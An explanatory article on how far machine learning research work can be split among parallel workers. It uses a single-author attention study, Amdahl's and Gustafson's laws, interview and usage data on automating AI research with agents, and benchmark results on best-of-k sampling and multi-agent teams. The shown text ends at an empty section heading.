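# Which machine learning research activities can be done in parallel

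## What parallel work means in AI research

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence, including chatbots, is based on it. Research in the field combines quite different activities, including thinking of a better method, coding it, running experiments, tracking down errors, interpreting the results and writing a paper. AI companies employ large staffs to do this work and increasingly give parts of it to AI systems.

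Work is parallelizable if having more workers do it at the same time shortens its wall-clock time, the time from start to finish. Ten teachers can mark a pile of exam scripts in about a tenth of the time one would need, but extra cooks don't shorten the time a loaf needs in the oven. AI research includes both kinds of work, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one project through.

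### One project from idea to paper

In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) tested several changes to attention, a component of the language models behind chatbots. The project is easy to follow because it has a single author and all the training ran on one graphics card.

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. At each word, its attention heads (small units, several to each layer of the model) give a weight to every word so far and pass on a weighted average of what those words contribute. The weights always sum to one, so Wang argues that a head cannot pass on nothing when none of the words matters, or clean up a contribution that is mostly irrelevant. Wang calls these missing abilities abstention and noise filtering.

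The project starts with reading. Several groups had already reported that a gate, a learned multiplier that turns a signal down, makes language models predict better, but they disagreed about why. Wang's idea was that a gate provides some abstention and some filtering, so each group had measured a different mixture of the two. Part of the argument is a few lines of algebra. The next step is to settle the design and write code for each of its eight versions of attention: the ordinary one for comparison, three that supply abstention, two that supply filtering and two that supply both.

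Training runs come next. A training run is the computation that produces a model. It starts with random values for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. It then repeats one step thousands of times, measuring how badly the model predicts a batch of text and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Wang's smallest models have about 10 million parameters and take 6,000 steps, or roughly ten minutes. The largest have 350 million parameters and take 177,000 steps, which occupied the card for 29 to 47 hours per run. An experiment is one or more training runs, or a set of tests on finished models, done to answer a question. The random starting values can affect results more than the small differences between versions do, so Wang trained each version from at least three starting points, or seeds.

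Researchers call the processing power used for this work compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economic model of AI progress, distinguishes inference compute, which is used to run a trained model, from the compute used for training and experiments. Inference compute matters here because the researchers may themselves be AI models. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, and each agent uses inference compute while it works.

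Runs also need checking. Wang trained three of the smallest models later than the rest, splitting each batch into smaller parts, and checked that they still received the same text in the same order. Besides comparing scores, Wang corrupted part of what the heads read in the finished models and measured how much worse each version then predicted. Wang found that in the smallest models the gain from a gate comes almost entirely from abstention, while in the largest, filtering contributes about as much as abstention.

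Other papers divide the process slightly differently. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, starts with formulating research questions and ends with refining new systems. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) separates engineering tasks from generating ideas.

### Search-like, divisible and sequential work

Suppose Wang had had help. What the helpers could usefully have done depends on which results each piece of work was waiting for.

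Some of the work is like a search, in which people can make many independent attempts and keep the best one. Wang tried three ways of letting a head abstain in the smallest models, where the prediction error started at about 4.21. Adding a fixed constant to the attention calculation reduced the error by 0.0160, letting each head learn the size of that constant reduced it by 0.0185, and putting an extra learned word at the start of every text reduced it by 0.0025. Wang then tried only the learned constant in the larger models. Three people could have tested one method each and compared results at the end. Large laboratories do the same thing on a larger scale. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, compared more than 30 variants of models with and without gates. It tested five positions for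 the gate inside the attention layer, training models of 15 billion parameters on 400 billion words and word fragments each time, and found that the best position was directly after the attention average.

Divisible work splits into different parts that several workers can do at once and then combine. To measure how far the benefits of abstention and filtering overlap, Wang needed four scores: ordinary attention, abstention alone, the filtering gate alone, and both together. Four machines could produce these scores simultaneously, but the calculation needs all of them. Wang never trained the gate-only versions at 350 million parameters, so the paper has no figure for the overlap at that size. In a search, which needs only the best result, a missing attempt matters only if it would have won.

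Combining the parts also takes care. Wang's scores are comparable because versions with the same seed were given the same text in the same order, and somebody has to arrange that before the machines start. Coordination cost is effort like this, spent dividing, explaining, merging and checking work instead of doing it.

In sequential work, each step needs the result of the step before. A training run is the clearest example. Step 100,000 starts from the parameters that step 99,999 produced, so a second graphics card cannot start in the middle of the run. More cards can help within a step. Wang's card processed each batch of 32 passages in four groups of eight, and four cards could have processed one group each, but the 177,000 steps would still have run one after another. Some stages of a project also depend on earlier ones. Wang had to finish training the models before corrupting their inputs,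 and anyone who uses small models to decide what deserves a long run has to wait for the small ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this sort of waiting among the bottlenecks of AI research, since it takes a long time to learn whether a change to the method improved a model.

The placements are inferred from which pieces of work fed into others, and are not Wang's own classification. The paper gives no timings for its human part, with or without helpers.

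How workers organise themselves can move a task from one class towards another. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a system for running several AI agents on one research problem, such as choosing the training data for a small language model. Its experiments compare four agents that explore independently, four that share their experience, and four that share it and take specialised roles. Independent exploration is a search, while specialised roles bring the work closer to divisible work, which requires the agents to coordinate.

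### Amdahl's law and serial depth

Computer engineers ran into the same problem in the 1960s, when some proposed connecting many machines to get past the limits of one. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, defended the single machine. About 40% of the instructions in production runs were for what he called data management housekeeping, and this part looked sequential. A special-purpose design might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The whole computation could therefore run at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors divided up the rest.

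Amdahl's paper contains no equation. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote out the formula that now goes by the name. Let a job take one worker one unit of time, and let s be the share of that time that goes on sequential work. With N workers the sequential share still takes s, while the remainder shrinks to (1 − s)/N, so

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

If a fifth of the work is sequential, ten workers need 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so they are about 3.6 times as fast as one. A hundred workers are about 4.8 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than 5 times as fast, because the sequential part always takes 0.2 of the original time. Amdahl's lower figure of five is this case, with the 40% of housekeeping cut in half. A project that takes one person ten weeks, two of them sequential, takes ten people 2.8 weeks and a thousand people slightly over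 two.

The formula assumes that one part of a job divides perfectly and the rest does not divide at all. Real projects have more complicated dependencies, which two measures from computer science describe better. *Parallel Algorithms*, by Blelloch and Maggs, defines the work of a computation as the total number of operations and its depth as the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. Similarly, a research project's serial depth is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets the project's shortest possible duration.

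Wang's largest models show the difference. The twelve runs at that size, four versions with three seeds each, took 29 to 47 hours apiece, so the single card needed between two and three and a half weeks to complete them. Twelve cards, each doing one run, would have finished in under two days. A thirteenth would have helped only by processing some of the text within each training step, because the serial depth of this part of the project is one long training run.

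Serial depth depends on the method as well as the problem, so changing the method can reduce it. Adding sixteen numbers with a running total takes fifteen additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one remains, also takes fifteen additions, but they fit into four rounds, each done in parallel. Similarly, a researcher with plenty of compute can train every version at every size at once. This removes the wait between small and large models, but it uses compute on large-model runs of versions that the small-model runs would have ruled out.

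*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) classifies a set of problems as inherently serial, including cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each new state depends on the previous one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, applies this point to AI research, arguing that more compute allows more streams of experiments to run side by side, but that speeding up any one stream takes better technology, such as faster chips.

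Gustafson published the formula for Amdahl's law to argue against it. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had run three physics programs, with sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's law predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs, but they measured 1,016 to 1,021. The law assumes a job of fixed size, whereas people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger job, and in Gustafson's programs the sequential part hardly grew with the job. He therefore proposed to hold the running time constant and ask how much more work gets done in it. If a fifth of the running time is sequential, ten workers do 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 times as much work as one worker would in that time.

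Gustafson's reply applies only partly to research. With more cards, Wang could have trained more seeds at 350 million parameters, where the benefit of abstention alone was 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 in the three runs, too scattered to give a reliable average. The paper would have been better, but it would not have appeared any earlier. Amdahl's version is the relevant one for someone who needs the result before starting the next project.

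### The parallelization exponent

People who study the overall pace of research rarely know its sequential share, so they use a cruder summary, the parallelization exponent λ (lambda). N workers produce N to the power λ times as much as one. At λ = 1 the work divides perfectly, and at λ = 0 extra workers add nothing. At λ = 0.5, ten workers produce about 3.2 times as much as one, and producing ten times as much takes a hundred workers. Averaging over random seeds follows the λ = 0.5 curve exactly, because the error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Ten times as many runs therefore make a measurement about 3.2 times as precise.

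In Tadepalli's model of AI progress, as in the growth models that economists have long used, λ is the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. It falls below 1 when several workers find the same thing, because only the first find adds anything. Coordination and waiting also reduce measured output, and their effects cannot be separated from duplication using λ alone. λ is also hard to estimate because, as Tadepalli points out, data on past progress identify it only in combination with other unknowns, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find.

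For small teams it hardly matters whether one reasons with Amdahl's law or with a fixed λ. For large ones it matters a great deal:

| Workers | Amdahl's law, one fifth sequential | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 times one worker | 3.2 times one worker |
| 100 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 1,000 |

Trammell objects that standard growth models use the same λ however many researchers there are. A fixed λ implies that enough engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. He argues that no number of engineers could do this with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test the improvements, probably over several rounds.

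Forecasts of AI progress depend on the bottom rows of that table. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, its owner can run as many copies as the available compute allows, far more than the number of researchers any laboratory could hire. Running more copies doesn't shorten sequential work, which takes less time only if each copy thinks faster or the experiments speed up.

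## How researchers' activities have been listed and timed

Applying Amdahl's law to AI research requires knowing what researchers do and roughly how long each part takes. Much of the evidence comes from asking them. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities open-ended questions. All eight had published at leading conferences or had similar experience.

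The eight researchers described their work as a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. Six stressed planning and hypotheses, but their accounts suggest that this part takes less time than implementing the ideas. All eight described coding and debugging as important and slow, and even those who had moved into planning and management spent much of their time on this work.

Owen did not time anyone, and warns that it is unclear how long it takes to form hypotheses, because people do this while designing experiments or reading other people's work. The finding that coming up with ideas takes little time is therefore an impression from eight conversations.

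Owen also showed the researchers two sample tasks from tests for AI systems and asked how much of their work would disappear if an AI could do such tasks alone. The first was to replace a model's attention with sparse attention, which needs less computation because each word takes account of only some of the others, then train the model a little further and test it. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, said this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". The second task was to fix a bug in code for graphics cards. A third researcher estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if debugging includes everything after the code first fails to work.

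By Amdahl's formula, if AI did the 60% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would finish in 40% of the time, or 2.5 times as fast. But the figure doesn't show whether ten human assistants could have done the month of work on sparse attention in three days. Perhaps they could have, by taking one variant each. Owen asked about handing work to an AI, and two people may still be unable to split a task that an AI can take over entirely.

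One answer does apply to working with many helpers. If an agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher asked, does the method not work, or did the agent make a mistake? Someone with fifty agents testing fifty methods would face that question many times, and checking the answers is coordination work.

### Thirty copies of each researcher

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, equally skilled and thinking 30 times as fast, which comes to 900 times as much mental work. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra compute to run the copies. Each researcher first considered a real project of at least a month, then the progress that would normally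 take three, ten or thirty years. They guessed that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were.

They expected the copies to speed up or improve experiment design, coding, theoretical analysis and the analysis of results. Most named the running time of experiments as the main thing that would not speed up as much. One said there was already a backlog of jobs waiting for compute. Another pointed to fields such as robotics, which need data from the physical world that the copies could collect only much more slowly than they think.

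If coding took less of researchers' time, small experiments would benefit more than large ones. Most of the work in a small experiment is coding, whereas large experiments lose little time to bugs because teams usually try them at a smaller scale first. Researchers could then run many more small experiments, but these cannot always replace a large one. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

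The five disagreed about how much better the copies would be at choosing experiments. One thought that people already do this well and that noise in the data limits how well anyone can do it. Others saw room for large gains, for instance because AI copies could read the entire research literature. They also disagreed about coordination. One researcher expected a company of AI workers to lose much less to poor communication and to having all information pass through executives. Another view was that companies already allocate their compute very efficiently.

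The scenario raises both the speed of thought and the number of workers, so it is hard to infer the effect of the extra workers from the guesses. Amdahl's formula illustrates this. A twofold speed-up means that the copies cannot shorten about half of today's research time: 50% if the 30 copies share the rest perfectly, and 48% if 29 of them contribute nothing and only the speed of thought counts. For a twentyfold speed-up, the figures are 5% and 2%. The same guess is therefore consistent with extra copies being extremely useful or useless. Even a single copy thinking 30 times as fast would speed up purely mental work thirtyfold. Every guess is lower than that, which fits the researchers' view that experiments are the main constraint.

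Forethought found the five through its professional contacts and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. One of the five objected to the premise, arguing that real AI systems would be much better than people at some things and worse at others.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the United States and the tasks they involve. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose tasks are very broad. In June 2026 Denain, Kwon and Ho proposed a finer list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Working from earlier literature and brainstorming, they described over sixty tasks and grouped them into six phases:

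| Phase | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployed systems, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

The phases have subdivisions. "Run", for example, splits into monitoring runs, keeping large groups of machines healthy, and keeping the service to users stable. Companies also use coarser divisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has only two categories, engineering and research, and puts overseeing model training under engineering.

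Epoch's three researchers then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2 it speeds up parts of the task, while a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4 it completes most of the task from a broad request, and a person corrects and approves the result. At 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The researchers call the ratings quite subjective and warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. For instance, an AI might never need to write a memo if it can pass on what it has learned in other ways.

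How they divided the tasks matters more for the question of parallel work. They split a task wherever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, and they made finer divisions in work that takes research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. Someone studying parallel work would split tasks wherever one part has to wait for another. The phases have inputs and outputs, which gives them a rough order, but the ratings don't reflect that order, so a task can score 5 and still hold up everything after it.

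### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, applied the list to the company's own staff. It sorted the tokens (words and word fragments) that OpenAI's coding agents produced by the type of research work they served. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January and kept growing, while technical help and the monitoring of runs also rose notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Owen's interviewees had described a similar pattern two years earlier, with a lot of engineering and not much planning. But tokens measure how much text an agent writes, so they can understate the importance of planning, where a short decision can determine months of work.

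Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), an article on a second report that OpenAI published in November. On an average day, more than two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once at their busiest moment. Such peaks are much rarer among all users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that just over a tenth of them ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

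Of all the published figures, these counts come closest to measuring parallel work, but they do not distinguish agents that share a task from agents that happen to run at the same time. Four agents running at once count as a peak of four whether they work on unrelated projects or on separate parts of one project. A researcher with four agents on unrelated projects gets more done in a month, much as Gustafson's programs did with more processors, but none of the projects necessarily ends sooner. Four agents on separate parts of one project might finish it sooner.

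OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeed without human help, grouping tasks by how long a person would need. According to the November figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users.

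Agents finished 25% of complex inference coding tasks without intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, described them as failing the other 75%, but that share would include any tasks that succeeded after a researcher stepped in. This could be a large group, since OpenAI's September figures showed that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. Correcting an agent also takes up its supervisor's time, which limits how many agents one person can run.

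OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents, so the rising success rates could partly reflect better choices of task. The September estimates covered only tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automated classifier could determine. OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects that as agents take over more work, the tasks hardest to automate will fill more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that compute may come to matter more too.

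A hypothetical question in the November report bears more directly on the value of extra workers. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. If that researcher considers both losses equally bad, losing 1% of the team's people hurts less than losing 1% of its compute. The question was about small changes from today's mix of people and machines, so the result can't be extrapolated to a laboratory with thousands of times as many workers.

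### Proposals for tracking automation

Epoch's researchers hope that an improved version of their list could be used for regular measurements, such as tracking the share of tasks that AI has automated. They also suggest asking researchers how much AI speeds up each task, sorting companies' internal usage logs by task, and using the list as a common vocabulary in the documents that companies publish with new models. They admit that turning the ratings into a forecast would be hard, because it would require knowing which tasks must be automated before AI progress becomes self-reinforcing.

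Anthropic has an index of this sort. Its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is nearly the same as a 4 on Epoch's scale. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It weights tasks by the human working time they take, so it would barely change if AI took over a decision that takes a person ten minutes but holds up a hundred colleagues.

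OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. METR, an independent evaluator, looked at results instead of activities. It estimated in November that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the gain to AI assistance. A measure like this includes any losses from duplication and waiting, but cannot show which activities they occurred in.

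### Monitoring a training run

Monitoring is the clearest example of the difference between automating a task and dividing it. Epoch defines monitoring as watching runs in progress, catching problems as they emerge and restoring the runs to a healthy state. At OpenAI, agents increasingly do this work, and they manage it without help about 80% of the time.

The second question is whether more workers would finish sooner, which for monitoring depends on the number of runs. A laboratory with a hundred runs going can divide the monitoring by putting one agent on each. If it has only one run, additional agents would all be watching the same numbers. Trammell at Epoch AI compares repeated research to a second copy of the same paper, which adds nothing to the first.

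Suppose one of Wang's 47-hour runs goes wrong at hour ten, while Wang is asleep, and Wang would not have noticed for another eight hours. One agent that catches the fault immediately saves those eight hours. Another 99 agents would add only a small chance of catching something the first one missed, and all 100 together could not shorten the remaining 37 hours of training.

Epoch's rating for monitoring would be the same for one run or a hundred, and OpenAI's 79% might be too, so neither shows how well monitoring can be divided among agents. The time a researcher used to spend on monitoring doesn't show this either, since an hour of checking might have covered one long run or sixty short ones. Somebody would have to time one agent and then several agents monitoring the same set of runs, and the result would depend on the number of runs.

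## What decides whether extra workers help

The name of an activity, such as monitoring, doesn't settle whether it is parallelizable. Four properties of the particular task settle most of it:

- how cheaply someone can recognise a good result
- whether different workers' attempts fail independently
- how much context the workers must share, context being everything a worker has to know to do its part
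- how many steps must follow one another (the serial depth)

In search-like work, whether extra workers help depends mostly on whether they can recognise a good answer and whether their attempts are independent. In work that can be divided into parts, shared context matters most. The evidence comes mostly from maths problems and office tasks, which are easier to score than AI research.

### Many attempts at one problem

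Suppose each worker solves a problem with probability p, and k workers try it separately. If their failures are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Best-of-k means making k attempts and keeping the best one. In the best case, if each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds 88% of the time, and at least one of fifty succeeds 99.5% of the time.

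Suppose instead that half the problems in a set are impossible for the workers, and that each attempt at the others succeeds with probability 0.2. A single attempt at a randomly chosen problem still succeeds 10% of the time. Twenty attempts at each problem solve 99% of the possible ones, or 49% of the whole set, and more attempts cannot raise the total above 50%. Both sets have the same success rate for single attempts, so that rate cannot be used to tell them apart.

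Copies of one AI model are closer to the second case. They have the same parameters, and so the same knowledge and gaps. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the copies' attempts differ, but this does little to help when a problem needs a trick that the model never learned.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed records of a small Llama model, made by Meta, that had tried each of 500 competition maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions. The success rate on any one problem hardly changed between sessions, so attempts at that problem behaved like independent tosses of one coin. The success rate did differ from problem to problem. Across the whole set, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.40, nearly all of it due to differences in difficulty. For larger Llama models on two other sets of maths problems, they estimated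 correlations of 0.41 to 0.61. The example set with half its problems impossible has a correlation of only 0.11, so real problems can vary much more in difficulty than the example. Bay and Yearick also proved that applying the formula to an average success rate always overestimates the result when problems differ in difficulty.

The example exaggerates how many problems are impossible. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the larger Llama models solved 98% to 100% of the problems at least once, though many were very unlikely to be solved on any one attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on each of 128 maths problems, the failure rate of a family of small models fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate over all the problems fell much more slowly, following a power law,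 because a few problems had tiny success rates. If the failure rate after k attempts falls as k to the power −0.3, for example, each halving requires multiplying the number of attempts by about ten. Under the independent formula with p = 0.1, each halving takes only about seven more attempts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those that share a developer or a basic design, so using different models may not fully prevent shared mistakes. Another remedy is to vary the instructions. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) argues that a single prompt tends to produce a cluster of similar answers and that more variety should improve best-of-k.

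Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, found that giving parallel attempts different strategies didn't help in a contest of 50 olympiad-level maths problems with a five-hour limit. Eight attempts with the same prompt, followed by a vote, solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Mixtures of four strategies, such as working backwards or starting from small cases, solved 38 to 40. Replacing the model with a smaller one from the same family reduced the score to 31, and giving the smaller model 32 attempts instead of eight reduced it to 26, because each attempt then had less time.

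### Recognising the right answer

The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but someone still has to find that attempt. In Bay and Yearick's set of 500 problems, at least one of the 256 attempts was right for 88%. The most common answer was right for only 45%, and this figure barely changed after about 64 attempts. When the most common answer is wrong, adding votes only makes it more likely to win.

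Nitarach reports a similar gap for a stronger model. At least one of twenty attempts was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, and at least one of a hundred was right on about 49, while the best voting run scored 42. Its votes came from only eight attempts, so the comparison slightly overstates the gap, but better voting could not have closed it entirely.

AI research problems don't come with known answers to check against, so the time and compute needed to recognize a good result vary enormously by task. Tests can check a piece of code in seconds. A ten-minute training run, like Wang's smallest, shows whether a change to attention helps a tiny model. Finding out whether the change still helps in a very large model takes a very large run, so twenty researchers with twenty proposals would mostly be waiting for compute. It may take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

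When checks are imperfect, extra workers also produce more wrong attempts that pass. Suppose one attempt in ten is right, and a test passes every right attempt and one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 200 attempts, 20 right ones and 18 wrong ones pass. With ten times as many attempts, 200 right ones and 180 wrong ones would pass, so the proportion stays the same and somebody has ten times as many to sort out by hand.

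### Passing context in messages

Workers who split a task need to know what the others are doing, and they can lose information when they pass it on. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that a team's messages cannot contain more information about the right answer than the full context they are made from, and usually contain less. A single agent that has the full context and uses it perfectly therefore does at least as well as one that relies on the messages. In their experiments, which gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens, the single agent won or tied at every budget except the smallest.

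The argument doesn't apply when no agent has all of C. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that messages add no information if every agent has read the same material, but that they can if each agent holds a different piece of it. Suppose three people each see one coin and want to know whether the number of heads is odd. No two of them can work out the answer by pooling what they saw, but all three can. A more practical case is a literature review with too much material for one agent to read.

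Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also examined nine published studies of agent teams. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single quick answer from one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model got several attempts, so the team's advantage often came from best-of-k sampling rather than teamwork. Discussion also uses tokens that could go to more attempts. If an answer is as long as the question, five agents who each answer, read the other four answers and try again use as many tokens as twenty separate attempts.

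*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, since the sender has to write it and the recipient has to read it. The recipient's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits how many workers can report to one agent. With a window of 100,000 tokens and reports of 2,000, the limit is fifty. A thousand workers would then need twenty managers to condense the reports further before the agent at the top could read them. Extra layers lose information and add steps that must run in sequence.

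Errors spread between workers because someone who gets a colleague's conclusion without the evidence tends to build on it, right or wrong. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that if each step of a hundred-step task is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only 37% of the time. Checking after every few steps prevents most of this buildup, but it takes more work and more messages.

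### Teams of agents on six benchmarks

The largest experiment on these questions is that of Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who work mainly at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: three agents work alone, and a last step strings their answers together without comparing them.
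- Centralised: an orchestrator gives work to three agents and checks what comes back, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who also talk to one another.

They ran these five architectures on six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Every system had the same prompts and tools and an average of 4,800 tokens for reasoning. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the worst and best kinds of team.

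| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Routine office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
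| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The largest gain came from centralised teams on financial analysis, which raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. To study a merger, one agent could read the regulatory news, another could read the company filings and a third could assess the likely effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined the results. On PlanCraft, teams did worse than a single agent. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although every agent could see the inventory and looking up the recipe took no time. Only the crafting agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens needed for planning.

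Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed 5% of the software faults alone and 35% in a centralised team. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone and 55% in its best team. The rule makes sense because a strong agent leaves its teammates less to correct but still has to spend effort communicating with them. It correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination had only twenty tasks and a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

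The 45% threshold is less certain than the general tendency for extra agents to help less as single agents get better. The threshold comes from dividing the estimated effect of adding agents, 0.040, by the strength of that tendency, 0.236, and converting the result into a success rate. The uncertainty range for 0.040 is −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be far from 45%. The tendency itself is no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks.

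Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer service, with a model playing the customer. Their team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser had a success rate 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. The team was handicapped because the orchestrator planned without a description of the database agent's tools. About three quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. The result shows that a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee a gain from adding agents, but it is weak evidence about better-designed teams.

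The study found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, compared with a single agent. These figures estimate, from the agents' working logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed. The researchers attribute the lower amplification in centralised teams to the orchestrator, which could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. The amplification figures did not help to predict success rates once the analysis included other features of the teams.

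Independent teams did badly on most benchmarks partly because nobody chose between their answers. The study therefore does not test best-of-k, which depends on someone recognising the best attempt.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to predict success rates from the model, the task and the team. It explained about 37% of the variation on held-out configurations (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing. They could hardly have added much, because each kind of team had one set of values for all six benchmarks. The full formula was better at picking the best architecture, which it did for 87% of the held-out configurations. But for each of three newer models, it picked the hybrid team and other teams did better.

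The token budget limits what can be concluded from the study about adding workers. Three or four agents had to share a few pages' worth of reasoning, so each had less than the single agent. This is the right comparison for someone with a fixed amount of compute, but a laboratory that adds agents usually gives each its own tokens and wants to know whether the work will finish sooner. Kim and colleagues measured success, not wall-clock time, so a team that scored the same as a single agent might still have been faster. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit from their team, it at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

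The teams were also small, with at most nine agents even in an extra test. In that test, a weaker Google model did best with seven agents, and a stronger one did best with fewer. The number of turns a team took rose faster than its size, and the researchers projected about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with seven for one. They did not try hundreds of agents, which might split into many small teams that rarely have to communicate with each other.

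### A chain of new ideas

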